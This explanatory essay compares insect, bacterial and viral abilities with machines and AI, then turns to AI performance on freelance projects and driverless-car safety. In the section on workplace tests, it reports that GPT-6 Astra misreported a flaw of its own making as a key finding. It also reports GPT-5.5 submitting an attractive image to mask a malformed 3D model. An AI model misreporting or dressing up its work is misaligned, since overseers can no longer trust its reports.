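A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and fewer than a million neurons. A fruit fly's brain is smaller. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published by Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues in October 2024, presents the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. The diagram covers one female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

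People usually estimate a brain's computing power by multiplying the number of synapses by the signals each one carries per second and by the arithmetic operations needed to imitate one signal's effect. The wiring diagram supplies only the number of synapses. It shows about 360 per neuron, so a bee with a million neurons of the same kind would have roughly 360 million. The other two numbers used below are guesses within a plausible range.

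| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per synapse per second | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Fruit fly, operations per second | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee, operations per second | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹² |

The high estimates are ten thousand times the low ones, and the truth could lie outside the range. Many insect neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of sending separate pulses that can be counted. Synapses also change in strength, and chemicals that spread through the brain alter how whole groups of neurons behave. All of these could raise the number of operations. But a machine may be able to do the same job without imitating every synapse, as the drone's 868 parameters suggest.

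The Raspberry Pi 4, the small computer on Ou and colleagues' drone, can do roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second. That is more than the middle estimate for a bee but hundreds of times less than the high one, so nobody can say whether the drone has more computing power than the insect it copies. Hardware can easily be faster than a bee at running an isolated circuit. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* describes a chip, built from electronic neurons, that runs a reduced form of the bee's path-integration circuit a thousand times faster than a bee does.

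The energy comparison is much clearer. A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram and uses around 0.05 watts in flight, most of it in the muscles, so its brain must use far less. The drone's Raspberry Pi 4 uses several watts, not counting the propellers. The drop of sugar solution in one of the bumblebees' puzzle boxes contained about 200 joules, which would keep a honeybee flying for over an hour or run the drone's computer, at four watts, for 50 seconds.

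### Simulated flies and insect-sized robots

If a brain's wiring determined its behaviour, a complete wiring diagram would be enough to copy a fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues tested part of this idea in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) by simulating the fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and the type of chemical the neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one.

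When Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They tested many of the model's predictions in living flies, and most were right. Nobody had trained the model to feed, so this is good evidence that the wiring contains a lot of information about behaviour.

But the simulation is a long way from a working fly. It treats all neurons as having the same basic electrical properties, and it doesn't learn. The 2024 wiring diagram also leaves out the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, although by 2025 other teams had mapped a brain and nerve cord together. Even for a much simpler animal, a worm with 302 neurons, a wiring diagram isn't enough by itself. Biologists have had one since 1986 and still can't predict everything the worm does.

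Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) simulated the fly's body in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. Their detailed model walks and flies realistically. A trained neural network controls it without using the fly's wiring diagram, so its movements provide little evidence about how a real fly's brain controls movement.

Real insects also keep walking after losing a leg, usually by changing their gait almost at once. Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a similar ability in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). Before the robot was damaged, a computer simulation had found thousands of ways for it to walk. After losing a leg, the robot tried a few of the most promising ones and in less than two minutes found one that worked. Developers now also train walking robots in simulations that disable motors at random, so that the robots can adjust as they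 walk. Both approaches depend on a great deal of simulated practice. An insect gets no such practice in its lifetime, though natural selection acted on its ancestors' walking for hundreds of millions of years.

Size is a harder problem. *Acrobatics at the insect scale*, a 2025 paper by Suhan Kim and colleagues at MIT, describes a flying robot that weighs 750 milligrams, about as much as seven honeybees. It could do somersaults and hover for 1,000 seconds, far longer than earlier robots of its kind. But it got its power through a wire, and an external computer did the calculations, using cameras around the room to track it. A larger drone, such as Ou and colleagues', can carry all of this equipment, but it weighs far more than an insect.

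Machines can therefore do many of the things insects are known for, including path integration, recognising home, matching and walking with a missing leg. For most of these, they need more weight, energy or practice than insects do. No machine has yet combined these abilities in a bee-sized body that carries its own power and finds its way over kilometres. This gap is mainly due to the limits of batteries, motors and chips, so it doesn't show that insects have a kind of intelligence that machines can't have.

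### The same tests for animals and machines

Most of these comparisons test the animal and the machine in different experiments. Giving both the same test is better. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated three-dimensional arena for this purpose, with tasks adapted from experiments on animals. The player earns points by reaching green and yellow balls and has to avoid red ones. Some tasks only require going to a visible ball, while others require remembering a ball that has rolled out of sight or using an object as a tool.

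More than 60 entrants submitted programs to a competition based on these tasks, without seeing the test tasks beforehand. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best programs did significantly worse than a child at everything except finding food, dealing with numbers, and "internal modelling", which includes navigating after the lights go out.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, 2024) gave 40 of the tasks to three language models that could also read images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with 59 children aged six to ten and with the ten best programs from the competition. The models passed some of the easiest tasks but hardly any of the difficult ones, and the children did better overall. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

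The comparison was unfair to the models in several ways. A model had to write a command such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10", and received one new picture only after the movement was over. It could turn past a ball without seeing it, and often narrowly missed the one it was aiming for. The children could steer continuously, so some of the models' failures were due to steering rather than understanding. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models began each task afresh and had at most 30 turns. All three models are also more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

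*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 newer models on nine tasks that psychologists use with rats and mice. The model received a plan or view of the maze drawn in text characters, and its only feedback was positive or negative rewards. As with a rodent, nobody told it the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a program that moved at random. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from four of eight arms without returning to one it has already emptied. Opus 4.7 did this every time, while Bugaud's figure for rodents is 70%.

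This doesn't show that the model is better than a rat at what these mazes were designed to measure. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published experiments that used other procedures. The animals in those experiments had practised for several sessions, which counts in the model's favour. But each of the model's scores is the best of three ways of displaying the maze, with only ten attempts at each. A model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score about 63% on average under this rule. In the water maze, rodents have to find a platform hidden beneath the surface, but the model's text map included a symbol for the platform.

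The text version also removes the need to see, balance and steer, which a rat has to do while working out where the food is. Moravec expected these abilities to be hard for machines, and the earlier models lost many of their points in Animal-AI because of poor steering.

The most surprising result was that most of the leading models did worse than rats in the shuttle box, one of the simplest tasks. A signal warns the animal that a shock is coming, and it has to learn to move to the other compartment in time. Bugaud puts rats at about 70%, based on animals that had been exercising, and sedentary rats at about 53%. Most of the leading models managed only 10 to 40%, although one much smaller model reached 95%. One model that did worse than the rats had solved the radial arm maze perfectly. A basic learning program that kept a table of which actions had been rewarded reached 100% in the shuttle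 box but never succeeded in the spatial mazes. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be too cautious about acting early on, when they have little evidence about the rewards.

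## Bacteria, viruses and self-maintenance compared with machines

Unlike rats and bees, bacteria have no neurons, but they find food, repair themselves and reproduce. So people who think machines lack something common to all living things often use bacteria as an example.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims with six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how they work. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it facing a new direction. On average a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

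The bacterium has little control over which direction it faces after a tumble, but it can delay the next tumble when food is becoming more concentrated. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it.

A small difference in run length is enough to move a bacterium towards food. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.1 seconds towards the food and 0.9 seconds away from it. One run each way, plus two tumbles, takes 2.2 seconds and brings the cell 6 micrometres closer. In a minute it gains about 160 micrometres, or 80 times its own length.

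To do this, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that bacteria are too small to get a reliable comparison between their two ends, so they compare the present with the recent past. ("Chemotaxis" means steering by chemicals.)

*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) describes the chemistry. Receptors on the cell's surface control CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to the protein CheY, which then makes the cell tumble. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps swimming roughly straight.

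The memory is in the receptors. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors and another removes them. More tags make CheA more active, which cancels out the effect of the food, but the tags take several seconds to catch up with a change. So the food molecules on the receptors reflect the current concentration, while the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration stops changing, the two effects balance and the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured an adaptation time of about seven seconds. Seven seconds after a sudden rise in food, about 37% of the response is left, and after fourteen seconds about 14% is left.

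Krembel and colleagues tested how much this memory matters by disabling the four tagging sites on one receptor in all 16 possible combinations. When all four sites worked, cells responded across a nearly ten-thousandfold range of concentrations. Each site contributed a little less than a factor of ten to this range, and cells with only one working site no longer spread towards the food on a soft gel.

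Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* senses its surroundings far less well than physics allows. Biologists had thought for decades that it came close to the physical limit, an idea Howard Berg and Edward Purcell proposed in 1977. In shallow chemical gradients, a typical cell captures about a hundredth of the useful information in the molecules reaching it, because its signalling chemistry is noisy. In a gradient about a centimetre long, it gets roughly 0.01 bits a second, so it needs about 100 seconds to gain as much information as one yes-or-no answer.

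The bacterium still finds food. According to Endres, an ideal cell that used all the available information would climb a gradient only a few times faster than a real one. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) attributes the bacterium's tolerance of bad measurements partly to averaging, since random errors tend to cancel out over many runs.

### A short program that does the same

A machine can use the same method with almost no computing power. *Bacterium-inspired Robots for Environmental Monitoring* (Dhariwal, Sukhatme and Requicha, 2003) describes a program that stores a single number, the last sensor reading. The robot moves, takes a new reading and compares the two. If the new reading is higher, it tends to keep going, and otherwise it turns in a random direction. In simulation, 100 of these robots still converged on the source when the decision about whether to turn had an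 error of 40%. The program was also tested on a real robot the size of a matchbox, which used it to look for a light.

A program can learn chemotaxis by itself. In *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025) simulated swimmers that began by running and tumbling at random and found their target in only about 0.6% of attempts. Swimmers that could sense their current distance from the target succeeded about 20% of the time after a million practice attempts. Those that also received one extra bit of information, whether they had just moved closer, succeeded about 94% of the time after half as many practice attempts.

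These programs have their own weaknesses. Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025), in *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, started a learning program near the smaller of two concentrations of food. Even after a long time, the program failed to favour the larger one unless they carefully chose its learning rate and amount of random exploration. But the basic behaviour is easy to copy, so it can't distinguish bacteria from machines.

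The chemistry is much more complicated than the behaviour. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* notes that some models of the steering system use as many as 158 equations, although one or two are often enough to describe the part that governs movement. Steering is only a small part of what the cell does. *E. coli* can live on glucose and a few salts, from which it makes all its proteins, membranes and DNA, and the equipment for making them. It also repairs damaged DNA. In a rich broth it can divide every 20 minutes, which would give one cell a billion descendants in ten hours if the food lasted. Dhariwal and colleagues' robot can't charge its own battery or build another robot.

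### Viruses adapt without maintaining themselves

Viruses have survived their hosts' defences for an extremely long time, even though a virus particle has no metabolism outside a cell, can't repair itself and never learns. This is a problem for the idea that living things are robust because they maintain themselves.

Phage λ (lambda), a virus that infects *E. coli*, normally enters through a protein called LamB on the cell's surface. In the laboratory, the bacteria evolve resistance by making much less LamB, and in about a quarter of populations the virus then evolves the ability to enter through a different protein, OmpF. This new ability requires at least four mutations. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the virus acquires them.

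The virus almost certainly doesn't get all its mutations at once. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a population contains about 6.3 billion particles, and that copying changes any given letter of the virus's DNA with a probability of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. If every particle is a new copy, about 485 of them have a change at that letter in each generation. But two given letters change in the same particle only about once in 27,000 generations, and these experiments last for about 960 generations. Collecting the mutations a step at a time is much easier if each step helps the virus to reproduce.

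In the population that Gupta and colleagues traced, the first mutation helped the virus only against the original bacteria, while the second helped only against resistant ones. By evolving resistance, the bacteria had made the later mutations beneficial. The researchers then reran the experiment with ordinary bacteria, which could evolve resistance along the way, and three of 12 virus populations evolved the ability to use OmpF. With bacteria that were resistant from the start, none of 12 did. That result could easily be luck, since there was about a 1 in 9 chance that all three successes would fall in the predicted group even if initial resistance made no difference. It is more convincing alongside their measurements of how well hundreds of variants of the virus reproduced in each type of bacteria.

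A lineage can also be robust even when its members are fragile. In RNA viruses, such as poliovirus and the virus that causes COVID-19, most mutations are harmful or fatal. *Why are viral genomes so fragile?* (Merleau, Pénisson and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to argue that this fragility may be useful. New infections often start from only a few particles. If slightly damaged particles can still reproduce, some of them will be among these founders, and the damage builds up from host to host, whereas if damage is usually fatal, the founders are more likely to be intact.

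In simulated epidemics, a strain that was more sensitive to mutations infected more people when the virus spread slowly, and a less sensitive strain did better when it spread fast. The model leaves out helpful mutations, though. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* compared two populations of a virus experimentally and found that being less sensitive to mutations was an advantage when the mutation rate was high. What helps a lineage persist seems to depend on how fast it mutates and how it spreads.

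There is also a limit to what any lineage can withstand. Suppose each particle would leave *R* descendants if copying were perfect, that each copy has *U* mutations on average, and that a fraction *p* of mutations are harmful. About e^(−*Up*) of the copies escape harm. If *R* × e^(−*Up*) is less than 1, the undamaged particles can't replace themselves. The critical mutation rate is therefore

*U* = ln(*R*) / *p*

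which is the result given in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* With ten descendants and 80% of mutations harmful, the limit is about 2.9 mutations per copy. If the virus became tougher, so that only 70% were harmful, the limit would rise to just 3.3.

### Robustness is not intelligence

The robustness of an individual differs from the robustness of a lineage, and neither is the same as intelligence. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives doses of radiation that would kill almost any other cell, but this resistance doesn't help it solve unfamiliar problems. A λ phage particle is easy to destroy and does hardly anything that Legg and Hutter would count as choosing an action.

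If the whole λ population counted as a single agent, it would deserve credit for finding a new way into the cell, but it would do very badly by Chollet's standard of efficient learning. It needed billions of particles and hundreds of generations to solve that one problem.

Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, takes a much more generous view, treating all organisms as cognitive agents and evolution as a form of learning. Slijepcevic even argues that the observing capacities of bacteria and humans do not differ fundamentally. Cognition can be defined broadly enough to make this true, but if detecting a chemical and responding to it is enough, the matchbox-sized robot is a cognitive agent too, and the definition no longer separates organisms from machines.

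### Who keeps the system running

Viruses depend on other organisms and are no less persistent for it. Critics sometimes point out that AI depends completely on people, but the details of that dependence matter.

| | *E. coli* | Virus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Gets it from food | Uses the host cell's | Uses electricity that people supply |
| Repair | Rebuilds its own parts | None outside a cell | People replace chips and restore files |
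| Reproduction | Divides | Makes a cell copy it | People, or software they run, copy the files |
| Individual learning | Chemical memory of a few seconds | None | Learns in training and uses earlier text during a task |
| Change over generations | Mutation and selection | Mutation and selection | People design and train new versions |

A virus makes its host copy it even when that kills the host. People keep AI systems running because they find them useful, and people can choose to stop. In this respect an AI system is more like maize, which people have bred so heavily that it can barely spread its seeds without them. Farming has made maize abundant, but it would struggle to survive if farmers stopped planting it.

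A trained model has one advantage over any organism in that its parameters are numbers, so people can keep exact copies and restore it after a failure. The chips that run it still wear out, and replacing them takes mines, factories and power stations. If everyone stopped working, data centres would soon shut down, but most bacteria would live as before.

This practical gap is huge, but it need not be permanent. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself by following a stored description and then copying the description. Cells use their DNA in much the same way. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, as a bacterium does.

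### The case for a difference in kind

Some biologists and philosophers think that better engineering wouldn't close the gap. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start from the fact that organisms produce themselves in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Enzymes in a cell control the reactions that make the cell's parts, including the enzymes. The parts depend on one another and together keep rebuilding the whole, an arrangement that Roli and colleagues call organizational closure. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) examine the history of the idea in *Genealogies of organizational closure*.

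An organism that stops rebuilding itself dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Roli and colleagues argue that this is where goals come from, even in bacteria. A chess program has only the goal its programmers gave it, and nothing happens to the program if it loses. Jaeger likewise concludes in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that artificial agents are not proper agents and won't become so.

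People designed the engine block to power a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it will open a coconut. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only work with the objects and properties in its original description of the world. It can combine them in new ways but can't discover a use that lies outside them. They conclude that organisms, which can discover such uses, do things that no algorithm could do, and that general intelligence is therefore impossible on computers as we know them. In their view, giving the computer a body doesn't help, because an algorithm would still control the robot.

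Even if nobody can list every use of an object, that does not justify the argument's conclusion that no program can find a new one. A program that simulates dropping coconuts on objects of various shapes, weights and hardnesses will discover that the corner of an engine block opens them, without being told so. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work this out if given the relevant properties and rules. But general facts about shape and hardness are relevant to many uses that the person who entered them never considered.

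The argument about problems with several steps is better. A robot that has to do three things before the coconut opens gets no sign of progress after the first two. That is a real difficulty, but organisms face it too. Phage λ acquires its four mutations only when the intermediate steps are beneficial, and the bumblebees with the two-step puzzle box never opened it until researchers had trained a demonstrator.

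Roli and colleagues also argue that a mathematician's insight is not algorithmic, citing Andrew Wiles's description of research as stumbling around in a series of dark rooms until one finds each light switch. That was a respectable position in January 2022, but it has been very hard to maintain since November 2026, when Claude helped to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One could still say that Claude reached the proof without having insights, but then insight isn't necessary for the result.

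Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an organism's actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that this history sounds like memory, which language models have in their parameters and in the text they have already processed. This is a fair objection to the claim as written, but Roli and colleagues could reply that an organism's history also builds the body that holds the memory, whereas training a model does not change its hardware.

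The argument by Roli and colleagues resembles one by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that general AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only a practical impossibility, given the mathematics available now. Roli and colleagues claim more than a practical impossibility, but they accept that a different approach, such as building robots out of living cells, might escape their objection.

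### Simulating a whole cell

If everything a cell does follows from its physics and chemistry, a detailed enough simulation should reproduce all its behaviour, including any new uses it finds for things. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a computer model of a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. The model combined 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. About 79% of the time, it correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without a particular gene. The model was an important advance for biology, but its errors show that it was far from a perfect copy of the cell.

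Roli and colleagues don't deny that computers can simulate some, or even most, of what organisms do. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a living system has "no largest model". He thought one could always extend a model to include a missing behaviour, but the model would still lack others. This makes the claim difficult to test, because any successful simulation can count as one more partial model. To make it convincing, they would need to identify something a cell does that no simulation could reproduce, and they don't. However, nobody has proved that a computer could simulate every physical process.

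A simulated cell isn't alive in the ordinary sense, because simulated food doesn't sustain a physical organism. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation, since a proof found by a simulated mathematician would still be a proof.

A patient on a ventilator can still think, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence requires staying alive by one's own efforts. The dispute is partly about definitions. Roli and colleagues adopt a list of requirements from Roitblat that includes setting one's own goals, while Legg and Hutter require only the ability to achieve goals. Even people don't choose their most basic goals, such as finding food when they are hungry.

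A machine whose goals came from within would be more independent, which isn't obviously an advantage. Roli and colleagues warn that an AI that chose its own goals might be impossible to control and would defeat the purpose of building a helpful technology.

### Evolution inside a computer

Roli and colleagues also predict that evolution in a computer can never be open-ended, meaning that it can't keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely. People have been trying to achieve open-ended evolution since about 1990, when the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra. Ray put an 80-instruction program that could copy itself into a simulated computer and let it multiply, with occasional random errors. The copies competed for memory and processing time. Before long, parasites that Ray hadn't written appeared. These programs had only 45 instructions. They had lost the instructions for copying and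 used a neighbour's instead, much as a virus uses a cell. Other programs then evolved resistance to them.

A later system, Avida, rewards its programs with extra processing time for doing logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study the evolution of a difficult operation, which checks whether two numbers match at each binary digit. When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved the difficult one. None of 50 did when it alone earned a reward, so the intermediate steps had to be useful, as with λ.

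But these worlds stop producing anything very new after a while. Roli and colleagues argue that Avida's organisms can use a new source of food only because the programmers made it edible when they set up the simulation. They think Avida's organisms are limited in this way because they lack the self-production that makes a living organism an agent with its own goals.

Viruses are hard to reconcile with that explanation. λ evolved a new way into the cell, even though it doesn't produce itself and no λ particle has goals in any useful sense. If λ gets these abilities from its host, it's unclear why a digital organism couldn't get whatever it needs from the computer that runs it.

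There are simpler possibilities. Avida's populations in the 2003 study had 3,600 members, compared with billions for λ, and its world contained very little to discover. Major innovations are rare even in real bacteria. Lenski has also kept 12 populations of *E. coli* evolving since 1988, and only one of them, after more than 30,000 generations, evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* notes that this depended on earlier mutations. The bacteria already had a protein that could bring citrate into the cell, but they didn't normally make it when oxygen was present. Roli and colleagues say organisms find new uses for old parts, and here mutation and selection, which computers can also run, produced one without any individual bacterium working it out.

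A bigger and richer digital world might therefore do better, though nobody has shown that it would keep producing new things indefinitely. More than thirty years of failure is some evidence for Roli and colleagues' prediction, even if their explanation is doubtful.

### Is general intelligence good for survival?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) disputes the assumption, made in most of these arguments, that general intelligence is a great advantage. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. When an asteroid helped to kill about 76% of species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food or could shelter in burrows or water. Klotz found nothing in the research on that extinction to suggest that intelligence helped,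 and mammals' brains grew larger afterwards.

The evidence on living animals is mixed. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die in the wild, and another in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction because their young take longer to raise and their litters are smaller. A trait can help individuals survive while making the species more vulnerable.

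Klotz also argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On this view, even a well-behaved artificial general intelligence would be dangerous, because the danger comes from general intelligence itself. Klotz therefore wants the people who build artificial general intelligence to show they can manage the risks.

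Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are groups containing many species, most of which may have died out, so it's unfair to compare their ages with that of a single species. Nothing with human-level intelligence was alive during the earlier mass extinctions, so we can't tell from them how such an organism would have fared. Unintelligent organisms can also destroy themselves. In 2018 Christoph Ratzke and colleagues described a soil bacterium that, in the laboratory, makes its surroundings so acidic that the entire population dies, although its species, like ours, has survived.

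Klotz more modestly concludes that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good long-term survival strategy. This is right, because humans are the only example and are a very young species. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to prevent its own extinction, which no other kind of organism can do on purpose. NASA tested one way of doing this in 2022, when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

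## How AI systems perform in workplaces, on roads and in homes

Experimenters can keep a chessboard or a maze the same between trials, but clients write vague instructions, road crews move cones overnight, and kitchens differ in layout. Robust AI systems should keep most of their test performance in these conditions. People have now used AI systems for enough paid work and driving to check this, but there is much less evidence about household robots.

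### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that professionals have already completed, mostly bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include architectural plans, product animations, video games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

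An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare this with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when judges reject nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

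In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Almost half of the agents' work was poor, more than a third was incomplete, and about a sixth included corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Models were improving rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning at the time, but they were clearly still not good at freelance work.

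Scores have risen quickly since then. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Date of results | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
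| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the improvement came from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour for each project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But better models must explain much of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even with more time and software, and Fable 5.2 scored more than twice the 17.9% of its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1.

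A modest improvement in a model's ability can more than double its automation rate. Suppose each project has ten requirements, and a client rejects any work that misses one. If failures are independent, an agent that meets each requirement 84% of the time will meet all ten in about 17% of projects (0.84¹⁰). Raising 84% to 91.5% increases that share to about 41%. For the same reason, an agent can improve for a long time while still failing nearly every project.

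Someone also has to check which projects failed. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, whereas human judges had passed it on 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude, malformed model. A judge has to open the model to notice the problem, and AI judges are often bad at operating the software needed to do so.

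AI models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. This resembles Moravec's paradox.

### What the index leaves out

The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that involve a team or conversations with the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These omissions probably make AI look better than it is at remote work in general. But the researchers also left out back-end programming, which is hard to show to judges and which current models do well, so the index may understate AI's abilities in that respect.

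Brand and Burnham mainly criticize the test for giving the agent everything it needs in the brief and files. In practice, clients often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen a draft, and office workers have to find the relevant information among hundreds of files. They therefore think that even a very high score would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the work, not that AI replaces whole jobs.

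The research institute Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff regularly do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models.

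Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models didn't meet the institute's standard for employees either. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If testers remove tasks as soon as AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

### Driverless cars from 1995 to 2026

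Driverless cars have been tested for much longer. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a journey across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. That result could easily have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Twenty years later Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless-car project, said he hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

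In October 2020 Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. The optimists had correctly predicted that driverless taxis would exist by 2020, but they greatly underestimated how long the taxis would take to work in most other places. Bar-Hillel had warned about this mistake.

Waymo's service has since grown a great deal. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with the service as of September 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), official California data show 1.53 million driverless rides in September, but the cars were empty for nearly half the miles they drove.

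By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
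| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

These numbers include crashes that other drivers caused. Injury crashes were 96% below the human rate at intersections, but only 48% below it for rear-end collisions. A driverless car can do much less to prevent being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.

How much safer Waymo appears depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo has 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.67 in San Francisco. The estimated human rates are 2.49 and 6.71, so Waymo's rate is 65% lower in Los Angeles and 90% lower in San Francisco. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Still, the estimated human rate for all injuries would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out Waymo's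 advantage.

Outside analysts have reached similar results. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of nearly 100 million miles of driving, which found 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. The data came from Waymo, but this is less of a problem than it would be for most companies' claims, because American law requires Waymo to report its crashes to the federal safety regulator.

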